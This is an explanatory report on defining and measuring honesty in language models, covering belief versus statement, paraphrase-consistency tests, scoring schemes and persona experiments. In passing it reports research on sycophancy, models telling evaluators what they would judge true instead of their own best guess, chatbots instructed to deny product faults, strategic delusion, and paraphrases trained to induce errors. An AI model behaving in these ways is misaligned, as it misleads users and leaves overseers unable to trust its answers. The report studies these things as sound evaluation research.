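# Measuring honesty in language models: consistency across questions and credibility with users

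## What it means to call a model honest

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words should come next, and a chatbot is a language model trained further to hold conversations. People ask chatbots about medicine, law and money, often on points they cannot check, so developers have made honesty one of their training goals, but they have been slower to define it. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) observe in *Honesty and Its Limits* that there is surprisingly little discussion of what makes an act honest or dishonest.

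Testers use the word "honesty" for two quite different measurements. Some ask a model the same question in many forms and count how often the answer changes. Others show a model's answers to people and ask whether the model seems to be saying what it believes.

Suppose a tester asks four models whether an astronaut standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. The correct answer is no. The tester asks each model the question in ten different wordings, then shows one of its answers to each of 100 users and asks them whether the model is being sincere.

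| Model | Wordings that get the model's usual answer | Users who think the model sincere |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 85 of 100 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 30 of 100 |
| C | 6 of 10 | 85 of 100 |
| D | 6 of 10 | 30 of 100 |

Models A and B are equally consistent, but users believe A and doubt B, perhaps because B is curt. Models C and D both contradict themselves, but users believe C and doubt D. Users believe C because each of them saw only one answer and had no hint that another wording of the question would have produced the opposite.

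The middle column measures internal consistency, or how consistently a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded or reframed without changing its meaning. The right-hand column measures external credibility, or how much users judge that a model is sincerely telling them the truth. Neither column records the answers themselves, so model A, which has the best marks in the table, may have given the wrong answer, "yes, it is visible," all ten times.

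### Statement, belief and fact

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, drew the distinctions that much later work starts from. They compare what a system states, what it believes and what is true. With S standing for any statement, their definitions run:

- Truthful: ∀S (states(S) ⟹ is true(S)). Whatever the system states is true.
- Honest: ∀S (states(S) ⟹ believes(S)). Whatever the system states, it believes.
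- Undeluded: ∀S (believes(S) ⟹ is true(S)). Whatever the system believes is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded must also be truthful. Model A may well be honest, because if it believes the Wall is visible, it is faithfully reporting a false belief. A model that holds the same misconception but says "no" only because its training rewarded that answer is truthful but dishonest, though Evans and colleagues expect a fully truthful system to be honest almost always. They also point out that a system that has no beliefs and never speaks meets all three conditions, so testers have to track how often a model declines to answer.

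A wrong answer therefore has more than one possible cause. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) divide failures of truthfulness into capability failures, where the model expresses a mistaken belief, and dishonesty, where it fails to convey the belief it has. They tried to show the difference on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest Llama 2 chat model got 29.9% right under the usual scoring, which counts the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. It got 59.2% when the researchers asked it how truthful each option was, and up to 69.8% when they read the judgment from its internal activity. They concluded that the model often knowingly gives answers that depart from its own concept of the truth. That conclusion seems hasty, because popular misconceptions are likely to appear in text, and assigning a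 sentence a high probability is not obviously the same as asserting it.

The model may also have no belief on the matter. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) assumes that when a widely used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely making something up than repeating a false belief it has learned.

A definition of honesty has to account for degrees of belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as one that names the value the system considers most probable, given what it has observed. By this definition, a model that assigns 60% probability to "not visible" and 40% to "visible" is honest if it answers "not visible" without mentioning its uncertainty. A system can always be honest in this sense, even when it knows too little to be truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments,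 honesty and truthfulness coincide once a system is capable enough and has enough information.

Many writers use "honesty" and "sincerity" interchangeably. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), which builds on a protocol for messages between software agents, calls a speech act honest if the speaker believes its content, and names this condition the sincerity clause. It checks truth separately, against the state of the environment. It helps to reserve "sincerity" for saying what one believes with the aim that the hearer takes it as one's belief. An actor who happens to believe a line in a play is not sincere in this sense when he says it, because he is not offering it to the audience as his opinion. Users judge this kind of sincerity when a survey asks them about a chatbot.

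### What consistency and credibility leave out

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) recommends evaluations that catch models contradicting themselves, on the ground that inconsistency implies the models asserted something they did not believe. Model C, for example, says in six wordings that the Wall is invisible and in four that it is visible. Either some of these statements were dishonest, or C holds contradictory beliefs, or its belief changed from one wording to the next. Inconsistency therefore implies dishonesty only if a model's beliefs are coherent and do not change between wordings.

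Language models often do not hold stable beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes model beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of people or animals, and notes that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. *BeHonest* (2024), a benchmark, treats consistency as one of three parts of honesty, along with self-knowledge and non-deceptiveness. It acknowledges as a limitation that changing answers may show dishonesty or may come from the way the architecture generates text, and that the benchmark does not distinguish between the two.

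Consistency does not prove honesty either. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes the hypothesis that "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness", on the grounds that the training text is mostly correct, so a model's consistent answers will mostly be correct too. That may hold on average, but it fails on questions where the training text repeats a popular error, and those are the questions where a consistent answer does the most harm. A consistent answer may also differ from what the model believes. If a shop's chatbot is instructed to deny that a product has a fault, it will deny the fault however the question is worded, so comparing its answers across wordings cannot show whether it believes the denial.

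Communication researchers have long treated credibility as a quality that the receiver of information perceives, a view that *Information Credibility in the Social Web* (2020) credits to B. J. Fogg and Hsiang Tseng. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) separates perceived competence, whether a source is able to give valid statements on a topic, from perceived trustworthiness, whether it is willing to pass on correct information. External credibility, in the sense used for model A, falls under perceived trustworthiness. A user can think a chatbot is well-meaning but badly informed. Research on political talk makes a similar distinction between belief-speaking, saying what one sincerely thinks, and fact-speaking, keeping to the evidence.

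Users cannot see a model's beliefs, so they can mistake an honest model for a dishonest one, or the reverse. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues give an example of each error. In the first, an honest speaker reports a truth she has investigated carefully, but the listener finds it so hard to believe that he concludes she is lying. In the second, a speaker deliberately misleads a listener by saying something true and keeps the listener's trust. Their account ties honesty to objective reasons for trust, which are those a fully informed and well-meaning bystander would use in advising the listener, whereas a user survey collects the reasons that users happen to have.

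Training can widen the gap between what a model says and what it believes. Friedl and colleagues prove that a system trained on an evaluator's judgments may give the answers the evaluator would judge true instead of its own best guess, if the training method doesn't favor some equally capable systems over others. This can happen even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training, as long as it would make mistakes in some situations outside training.

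### Wider accounts of honesty

Most later writers have required more than a match between statement and belief. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the definitions in use and reduces them to self-knowledge and self-expression. A model has self-knowledge if it recognises what it knows and what it does not, so that it can say "I don't know" or give an appropriate degree of confidence. It has self-expression if it faithfully conveys the knowledge it has, whether from training or from the text in front of it. The flat "no" from a model that is 60% sure meets the definition of Friedl and colleagues but falls short on self-knowledge, because it leaves out the doubt.

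Internal consistency has a modest role in this scheme. Li and colleagues treat large swings in a model's answers after slight changes of prompt as a symptom of poor self-expression. They put sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate, under the same heading. They do not include external credibility as a part of honesty.

In *Position*, an argument about how to apply the principle that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) draw a different distinction, between epistemic and interactive honesty. Epistemic honesty is openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Interactive honesty concerns conduct towards users: staying objective without pandering, being clear, and neither misleading people nor offering false reassurance. Interactive honesty and external credibility both involve the user,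 but interactive honesty is something the model does. A model that refuses to flatter users shows interactive honesty, and may lose their confidence as a result.

*Honesty and Its Limits*, by Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, goes furthest. It defines an act as honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. In conversation, this means following the philosopher Paul Grice's Cooperative Principle, under which speakers should contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. They should give enough information, say what is true as far as they know, and be relevant and clear. One of the paper's examples shows how a misleading answer can meet the thin definition. John asks his new girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. Mary replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two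 weeks, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with him the night before. Her reply is true and she believes it, so she is both honest and truthful under the 2021 definitions.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues use the wider account to answer an objection that Evans and colleagues raise against honesty as a standard. If a system gains by stating a falsehood but must believe whatever it states, it has an incentive to acquire the false belief, which they call strategic delusion. In Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' example, a detective takes a pill that makes him believe the Earth is flat so that he can pass a flat-earth society's lie detector. His words at the meeting are honest on their own, but they are part of a deception he planned, and an honest agent would not have taken the pill. This reply works for an agent that plans, but it is weaker when training gradually instils a convenient belief,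 or a developer puts it there, without any planning by the system.

The wider account also complicates any test that counts changed answers, because a speaker can honestly give different answers while holding the same belief. A careful speaker who has read the weather report can say "it won't rain" to a friend deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but should hedge if the friend is planning a hike that rain would make dangerous. A creationist teacher may honestly state evolutionary theory in class, where her personal opinion is not the point, but would be dishonest if she told friends it was her own view. Chatbots have no such settled role. Users treat the same system as tutor, friend, lawyer and therapist, sometimes within one conversation, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that the norms of honesty stay unclear as long as the role is unclear. A fair consistency test has to keep the purpose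 and stakes of a question fixed while varying its wording.

The thin definition is still better for measurement. Under it, a model is honest when its statements match its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. The definition does not cover Mary's case, but a tester can check a statement against a belief without first settling what the conversation was for, provided that the model has beliefs.

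### Whether models believe or assert anything

Truthfulness, honesty and sincerity require progressively more of a model's mind. Truthfulness requires only that the model's sentences mean something. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the view that they do, and so can be true or false, while allowing that there are good reasons to think chatbots lack communicative intentions. Honesty also requires a belief, and sincerity requires both a belief and an assertion, which is the act of offering that belief to a hearer.

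The strongest evidence that models have beliefs comes from their behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a given player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. They gave each model sixteen prompts about every case. Three asked for a likelihood, and thirteen asked for a decision, sometimes framed as a bet or in terms of how bad a mistake would be. They assumed that all sixteen answers depended on a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

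This worked well for highly capable models. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they stayed accurate for framings and domains not used in the fitting. Weak models were far less predictable, and their decisions shifted with the framing even when the stakes were mathematically the same. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

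Smolin and Wilder admit that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The strength of that objection depends on how demanding a definition of belief one uses. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the standard attempts to debunk talk of model minds tend to assume their conclusion, and that having beliefs and desires, unlike having conscious experience, may not require much. The experiment also covers only one-off judgments about yes-or-no facts, and none of its three tasks gave the models a reason to mislead. It supports the claim that capable models have something belief-like to report, but it doesn't test whether they still report it when they have something to gain by lying.

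The sceptics have a stronger case when they deny that chatbots can make assertions. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to think they can: chatbots seem to have the function of informing people, they switch between stating, asking and pretending, and they defend or retract their claims when a user challenges them. Critics reply that a system trained on text alone does not understand its sentences, lacks the beliefs and intentions that assertion requires, and does not reason about its hearer's mind. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn object that only something that others can sanction for breaking the rules of assertion can assert. They imagine a thermometer with a complaints button that recalibrates itself after enough presses. People can track its reliability and correct it, but they can't sanction it, because it has no interests that a bad reputation could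 harm. Butlin and Viebahn say the same is true of chatbots.

An experiment on Moore's paradox gives the sceptics some further support. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested twelve models and found that most of them judge such sentences much as people do. The models also accepted the sentences more often when the speaker was only reading a line aloud. With reasoning switched on, that change raised acceptance by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence. But when the models were asked what a speaker in a given state of mind could say, and separately what state of mind lay behind a given sentence, the two sets of answers were inconsistent. The reasoning traces suggest that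 the models were recalling a known rule about the paradox. They have learned which sentences break the rules of assertion, but it is less clear that they apply those rules to speakers, including themselves.

Williams and Bayne settle on a middle category, proto-assertion, which they model on how children learn to make assertions. That seems about right given current evidence, and it means that "sincere" fits a chatbot less well than "honest" does.

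### A working definition of belief

Researchers can measure honesty without settling this dispute if they define "belief" as something both sides can observe. One workable definition is the answer a model gives consistently when asked neutrally. This follows the pragmatic approach of *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, which attributes a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise looks for answers that hold across related questions. Suppose a model says ten times out of ten that a product has a known fault, and then tells a customer that it has none. Someone who thinks models have minds would call this a lie, while a sceptic would call it a mismatch between two sets of outputs. They would still agree on what happened and the customer would have the same reason to complain.

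The definition has limitations. A model with no stable answer has no belief, so it can be neither honest nor dishonest on that question; model C, at six out of ten, may be in that position. A belief may also depend on the particular conversation as much as on the model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and found that about half the variation in the probabilities they gave came from which line of reasoning the model had happened to follow. And a model that conceals its view even under neutral questioning will pass as honest, because the concealed view is never recorded. Evans and colleagues had a related worry, that a developer could build a system whose beliefs nobody can read. This is one reason they preferred a standard of truthfulness, which a checker can apply by comparing what the system says with the facts.

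Under this definition, testers use consistency across neutral wordings to establish whether a model has a belief at all. They need to know this before they can test its honesty, which means checking whether the model still states that belief when it has some reason to say something else.

### Clashing terms

This report uses internal consistency and external credibility to sort the literature, but they are not an established pair of standards, and other papers use both terms in different senses. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) presents consistency across contexts as a measure of a model's "credibility", whereas this report calls it internal consistency, the left-hand measurement in the Great Wall table. Zou and colleagues describe honesty itself as consistency between a model's outputs and its internal beliefs. The meaning of "lie" also varies. Evans and colleagues apply it to a falsehood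 strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, whether or not the speaker believes it.

Consistency in this sense is most likely to be confused with internal consistency in psychology, which means that people answer related items on a questionnaire in similar ways. For example, someone who agrees with "I enjoy parties" also agrees with "I like meeting people". The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers become more closely correlated. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models often score above 0.8 on personality tests with fixed answer choices but give unreliable results when researchers use a parallel form of the same test. A paper can therefore report high internal consistency for a model that changes its answers when the wording changes. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns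 that a very high alpha can mean the model is fitting its answers into a coherent story instead of answering each item independently.

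## Testing whether a model gives the same answer to rephrased questions

To measure internal consistency, a tester chooses facts, words a question about each in several ways, checks that the versions mean the same thing, collects the model's answers, decides which answers match, and computes a score. A poor choice at any step can make the model look more or less consistent than it is.

One example question is who first reached the South Pole. The correct answer is Roald Amundsen, who arrived in December 1911, about five weeks before Robert Falcon Scott.

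### Choosing the facts

The easiest facts to test have one short answer that does not change over time. A question about house prices can have several correct answers, depending on the date and place, so a model may vary its reply without contradicting itself.

A model can also look consistent when the questions are too hard for it. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of mathematical problems. They graded each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, got almost nothing right on SimpleQA in any wording. It could name a different wrong person every time and still look perfectly consistent, because every answer would be graded "incorrect".

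Some testers avoid the problem by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly in the original wording. That removes most of the questions the model knows nothing about, but it also biases the result. If a model is guessing and is right half the time, it will get about half of the kept questions wrong when they are reworded, so rewording will seem to have caused a 50% error rate even though it had no effect. Faghih and colleagues guard against this by also counting the questions that a model got wrong at first and right after rewording.

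### Writing the paraphrase set

A paraphrase set is a group of questions that a tester has confirmed to have the same meaning and the same correct answer. Testers usually have a language model draft the questions. The instructions in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) are to find the one central proposition, then write questions with the same truth conditions and no new sub-questions. For example, "Which explorer got to the South Pole before anyone else?" is a valid paraphrase of "Who first reached the South Pole?" "Who led the first expedition to Antarctica?" is invalid because it is about a different event, and "Who first reached the South Pole, and when?" is invalid because it adds a sub-question.

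Paraphrases that stay close to the original wording make a model look more consistent than it is, because they rarely change its answer, while paraphrases that differ more may change the question's meaning. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several paraphrasing models on TruthfulQA. Qwen3-4B kept the meaning 98% of the time but had a diversity score of only 0.40, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for diversity but kept the meaning only 65% of the time. Faghih and colleagues asked their paraphrasing model to change structure and tone, then discarded any paraphrase whose word overlap with the original was 80% or more.

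Rewording a yes-or-no question can also reverse its correct answer. A consistent model that answers yes to "Did Amundsen get there before Scott?" must answer no to "Did Scott get there before Amundsen?" In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) admit to a mistake of this kind. Their benchmark tests whether judge models (language models that grade the output of other models) change their verdicts when the grading instruction is reworded. In the first version, one template reversed the meaning of yes and no, so every judge appeared less consistent than it was. Because of this and other faults, they rebuilt the benchmark from scratch.

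### Checking that the meaning is the same

Faghih and colleagues ran two automatic checks on each paraphrase. A judge model checked whether it asked for exactly the same information as the original. A second model then tested whether the content of each question followed from the other. A test in only one direction could pass a paraphrase that had dropped a condition. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had also written the paraphrases, so it may have missed its own mistakes. Human review is more reassuring, since people who looked at about 1,250 pairs agreed with the pipeline on 92 to 98% of them.

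Even a low error rate in paraphrasing adds up over a set. If each paraphrase has a 5% chance of changing the question's meaning, a set of seven has a 30% chance of containing at least one that does. This most distorts scores that count a whole set as inconsistent when a single answer differs.

Testers cannot avoid the problem by using only the best wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that no paraphrase of a judge's instructions did best across all datasets. Similarity in meaning between two paraphrases also only weakly predicted whether the judge would give the same verdict under both. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differences in wording rather than meaning.

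### Collecting several answers to each wording

Language models normally pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next word. Faghih and colleagues used this kind of deterministic decoding so that they could attribute any change in an answer to the wording.

However, deterministic answers don't show how strongly a model prefers one answer to another. A model that favours Amundsen over Scott by 51 to 49 gives the same answer as one that is certain, though a trivial rewording might change the first model's answer. Deterministic testing also differs from ordinary use, where chatbots usually answer with some randomness. Sampling many answers to each question shows how strong the preference is, but takes more computation. *Is This Your Final Answer?* found that its estimates stabilised after about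 20 answers per question, and used 30 to be safe. Each question needs a fresh conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may simply repeat it.

### Deciding when two answers match

Three replies might be "Amundsen", "Roald Amundsen" and "the Norwegian party under Amundsen". A program that compares the exact text will count these as three different answers. Simple rules can match numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4, but testers usually rely on a judge model for open-ended replies.

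*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid scoring causes much of the reported inconsistency. When a judge model marked the answers instead, accuracy varied much less across paraphrased prompts. This held even for two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose accuracy under the judge had a standard deviation of less than two percentage points.

Rigid matching certainly creates false disagreements, but the paper goes too far in concluding that the variation is an artifact of the evaluation and not a real inconsistency in the models. Its evidence is average accuracy over many questions, which can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The judge is also a language model and is itself sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges and found that rewording the instruction reduced agreement on all four of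 their grading tasks. A tester who uses a judge should therefore keep its instruction fixed throughout and have people check a sample of its matches.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose the tester asks the South Pole question in eight wordings, once each, and the model answers Amundsen (A) six times and Scott (B) twice. The tester can score this in several ways.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
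| Majority share | 6 of 8 wordings get the most common answer | 0.75 |
| Pairwise agreement | 15 pairs agree on A and 1 pair on B, out of 28 | 0.57 |
| Correct on at least one wording | yes | 1 |
| Correct on every wording | no | 0 |

Majority share is easy to explain but does not reflect how the minority answers are distributed. If the two minority answers had been Scott and Shackleton, the majority share would still be 0.75, but pairwise agreement would fall to 15 of 28 pairs, or 0.54.

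A model that answers at random still gets more than zero on both scores. If it chose between Amundsen and Scott by coin toss for each of eight wordings, its majority share would average 0.64, and its answers would split 6 to 2 or more lopsidedly 29% of the time. One question is therefore weak evidence about a model, and testers need to average over many.

The last two scores also depend on the number of wordings. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right on each wording has a 66% chance of being right on all four wordings, but only a 43% chance of being right on all eight. Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer on at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge. That is reasonable for obscure open-ended questions, whose answers are hard to guess. It would be far too generous here, since the coin-tossing model has a 255 in 256 chance of saying "Amundsen" at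 least once.

A 6–2 split could mean that the model says Amundsen 75% of the time whatever the wording, or that six of the wordings always produce Amundsen and the other two always produce Scott. The tester can find out which by using each wording several times.

- If wording doesn't matter, two answers to the same wording agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 of the time, and so do two answers to different wordings. Rewording costs nothing.
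- If wording decides the answer, repeats of one wording always agree, while answers to different wordings agree 0.57 of the time. Rewording costs 0.43.

Bellibatlu and colleagues use the same subtraction. They give each item to a judge four times, twice in each of two wordings, and subtract the agreement between repeats from the agreement between wordings. They don't interpret the difference when repeats agree less than 90% of the time, because a judge that already contradicts itself has little agreement left for rewording to reduce, and its noise can be mistaken for stability. In a pilot, a wrongly set decoding parameter lowered the agreement between repeats enough to hide the whole effect. Under this rule, a tester who measured 0.625 on repeats should report that the model's answers are unstable and draw no conclusion about wording.

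The kind of answer also matters. Rewording did the most harm when the judges had to rate a summary from 1 to 5. The loss was about three times that on the next worst task, and it was still the largest with the ratings collapsed into two categories.

Overall accuracy can stay almost the same when questions are rephrased, even if many individual answers change. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's answer to the original wording with its most common answer across the paraphrase set. On TruthfulQA, 16% of GPT-3.5's answers changed label, but its accuracy rose by only half a percentage point because gains and losses almost cancelled out. 31% of its paraphrase sets contained more than one label. Across all models and benchmarks, overall accuracy typically moved by no more than five points, while up to 23% of questions changed label. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures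 may well be lower for current ones, but averages can hide changes in newer models too.

### Paraphrases chosen to cause errors

An ordinary paraphrase set estimates how often rewording changes an answer. Yu and colleagues looked for the worst case instead, by training a small language model to write paraphrases that cause errors. In the first stage of training, they rewarded it for varying the wording while keeping the meaning. In the second, they added a reward for paraphrases that another model got wrong after answering the original question correctly. They withheld the reward if DeepSeek-V3, acting as a judge, found that a paraphrase had changed the meaning.

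They then tried the paraphrases on questions that various models had answered correctly. On TruthfulQA, a single paraphrase led Qwen2.5-7B to a wrong answer 46% of the time, and at least one of five paraphrases did so 86% of the time. GPT-5's rates were much lower, at 6% and 15%.

The figures for GPT-5 are small enough for faulty paraphrases to matter. People who checked a sample of 100 questions found that 83% of the first paraphrases kept the original meaning, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% over the whole set. If the people were right, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepted a few percent of the paraphrases. That could account for a good part of GPT-5's 6%, but hardly for the 46%.

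The special training also seems to have mattered less than one might expect. With only a prompt and no such training, DeepSeek-V3 misled Qwen2.5-7B 51% of the time with one paraphrase and 85% of the time with five. But the prompt suggested confusing constructions, including double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. Few people ask questions that way, so these rates show how badly a model can do rather than how it does with ordinary users.

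The same paraphrases can serve as training data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them, pairing each with the correct answer, and then tested it with eight new paraphrases of each question. On SimpleQuestions, the dataset they had trained on, the share of questions it got right in every wording rose from 6% to 17%, while the share it got right in at least one wording fell from 38% to 35%. Both changes were smaller on a second dataset, PopQA, but in the same directions. The directions were also the same when other models wrote the test paraphrases.

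The model's answers became more consistent, but it didn't learn much. It was now wrong every time on some questions it had occasionally answered correctly, so training for consistency can also produce stable wrong answers. Yu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, so some of the gain may come from extra training on this type of question and would have appeared with ordinary wordings too.

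### Putting neutral context before the question

Any test that rewords a question relies on its meaning staying the same. *Is This Your Final Answer?* instead leaves the question unchanged and puts an irrelevant sentence before it. The paper calls this method Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3).

One question is which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The altered version puts this sentence before the question: "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." The added sentence should be on the same topic as the question without making it easier or harder to answer. GPT-4.1 wrote these sentences, and the researchers discarded any that were too similar to one another. They collected 30 answers to each question alone and 30 with added context, then used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to check which answers matched.

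C3 is one minus a distance between the two sets of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the main version, the distance is half the square of a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. For short answers that either match or don't, the formula works out as

C3 = 1 − ½ Σₐ (pₐ − qₐ)²

where pₐ is the share of plain answers that are a, and qₐ is the share of answers with added context that are a. Suppose a model answers Amundsen 90% of the time and Scott 10%, and added context changes this to 60% and 40%. The squared differences are 0.09 and 0.09, so C3 is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. If context moved every answer from Amundsen to Scott, C3 would be 0.

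C3 therefore measures how much the answers shift, not how well they agree. Squaring makes moderate shifts look small, so a model can score 0.91 even though its rate of wrong answers has quadrupled. A model that splits evenly between Amundsen and Scott, with or without context, gets a perfect 1. So does one that gives sixty different answers to the sixty prompts, because the estimated difference between two scattered sets is zero. The paper also tries a simpler version, the average agreement between plain answers and answers with context, which gives scattered answers a low score, as a measure of consistency should.

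The researchers tested whether C3 could pick out the questions that a model gets right, using 16 main models on six benchmarks and ten more models on one benchmark only. They compared it with agreement among repeated answers to one prompt, agreement across paraphrases, and the model's stated confidence. The table gives the chance that a question the model usually gets right has a higher score than one it usually gets wrong, averaged over the 16 models. Guessing would give 0.5.

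| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated sampling | Paraphrasing | Self-reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |

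C3 comes first on every benchmark, and self-reported confidence is close to useless. But C3's advantage over repeated sampling is only 0.020 on the statistics questions and 0.015 on the biographies, and repeated sampling does better on a separate measure of how well each method finds incorrect biographies. Repeated sampling can also beat C3 for particular models. With GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, it scores 0.762 and C3 scores 0.742.

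The largest gain is in calibration on SimpleQA, where the average gap between a model's score and its actual share of correct answers was 0.166 for C3, 0.393 for repeated sampling and 0.778 for self-reported confidence. This result is hard to reconcile with the formula. Models fail most SimpleQA questions, so a small gap requires low scores. But the formula raises the score when answers merely scatter, and gives a low score only when context moves a model from one firm answer to another.

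There is also reason for caution about the paraphrasing column. On SVAMP, the calibration gap is exactly 0.015 larger than with repeated sampling, and each of the three other measures is exactly 0.020 lower, for all 16 models. Separate measurements would almost never produce such identical differences, so the table is weak evidence that neutral context works better than paraphrasing.

The idea behind the method is still useful and easy to try. Random web text unrelated to the question did nearly as well as GPT-4.1's sentences at ranking SimpleQA questions (0.801 against 0.823). The researchers also confirmed on the statistics questions that the added sentences did not raise or lower accuracy overall. This rules out a general bias, but an occasional sentence could still hint at the answer. A tester could add neutral context to a paraphrase test as a second kind of variation and use the simpler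 agreement score for both.

### Changing the format, the examples or the person asking

Earlier work used "consistency" more loosely. *BeHonest*, a 2024 honesty benchmark, tested the consistency of nine models in four scenarios, none of which involves rewording a question as described above.

The first test changes the layout of the prompt, such as its spacing and capital letters, and measures the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy. The difference ranged from 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4o to 6.5 for Llama2-13b. The second test shows the model worked examples in which the correct option is always (A), and measures how much of its accuracy the model loses. Llama2-7b lost 82% and GPT-4o lost 8%, and both lost less when they reasoned step by step before answering.

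In the third scenario, the model judges whether its own earlier answer was reasonable. In the fourth, a user replies "Are you sure?" and suggests a wrong answer. Of the nine models tested, Llama3-70b had the highest rate of endorsing its own answers (94%) but the lowest rate of keeping them when the user objected (34%). The benchmark hides this contrast by averaging the four scenarios into one consistency score. The user's objection also gives the model a reason to change its answer, so the fourth scenario tests resistance to pressure more than consistency. And because the benchmark scales each result between the best and worst of the nine models, adding a tenth could change the other models' scores.

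In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) kept the question fixed and varied who was asking it. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, mostly political, and attached to each request a description of one of 100 invented users, or personas. The personas' ages, occupations and other details matched the US population. A program converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the replies that different personas received. Average similarity ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok-4. Any two replies about gun control will resemble each other to some extent, so these scores don't measure the share of facts the replies have in common.

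To separate the effect of the persona from random variation, the researchers also gave each model the same persona 100 times. For 20 of the 25 models, replies varied more across personas than across repeats of one persona. When the researchers instead compared which people and organisations the replies named, this was true of only 14 models, close to what chance would produce. They ran this control on only one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food, so it doesn't show how much of the variation on the other 14 topics came from the persona.

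Replies can also differ without being inconsistent. When asked whether the US–Mexico border was secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler explanations, comparing border documents to a library card. Qwen3-Max tended to open with facts about enforcement for older users and facts about geography for younger ones. The second difference is more troubling, because users who compared their answers might trust the model less. But a request for five facts has many correct answers, and a model can choose among them without contradicting itself. A stricter test would try every persona on every topic and ask questions with only one right answer, so that if two users got different answers, at least one would be false.

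## Finding out why the answers differ, or why they agree

A model that names Amundsen in six wordings out of eight and Scott in the other two has a majority share of 0.75, whatever the reason for the difference. It may be guessing, have misread two of the questions, or have picked up a hint that the user favours Scott. *BeHonest* acknowledges that only some of these causes are related to honesty. A perfect score is no easier to interpret, since a model can name Scott all eight times because it learned a mistake or because an operator told it to.

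Each cause predicts something different about how the model will answer further questions, so a few follow-up tests can usually narrow the possibilities.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Follow-up test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers differ | The model does not know | Repeat one wording 20 times in fresh conversations | The answers scatter although nothing has changed |
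| Answers differ | It holds the belief weakly | Ask about related facts, then put distracting text before the question | One answer leads, but the model gets related facts wrong and the text shifts its answer |
| Answers differ | It misreads a wording | Repeat the wording that got the odd answer, and have the model restate the question first | The odd answer keeps coming back, and the restatement changes the meaning |
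| Answers differ | It yields to the user | Ask again in a fresh conversation, without the user's opinion | The original answer returns |
| Answers differ | It tailors its answer | Change only the description of the user, on a question with one right answer | Answers vary more between users than between repeats |
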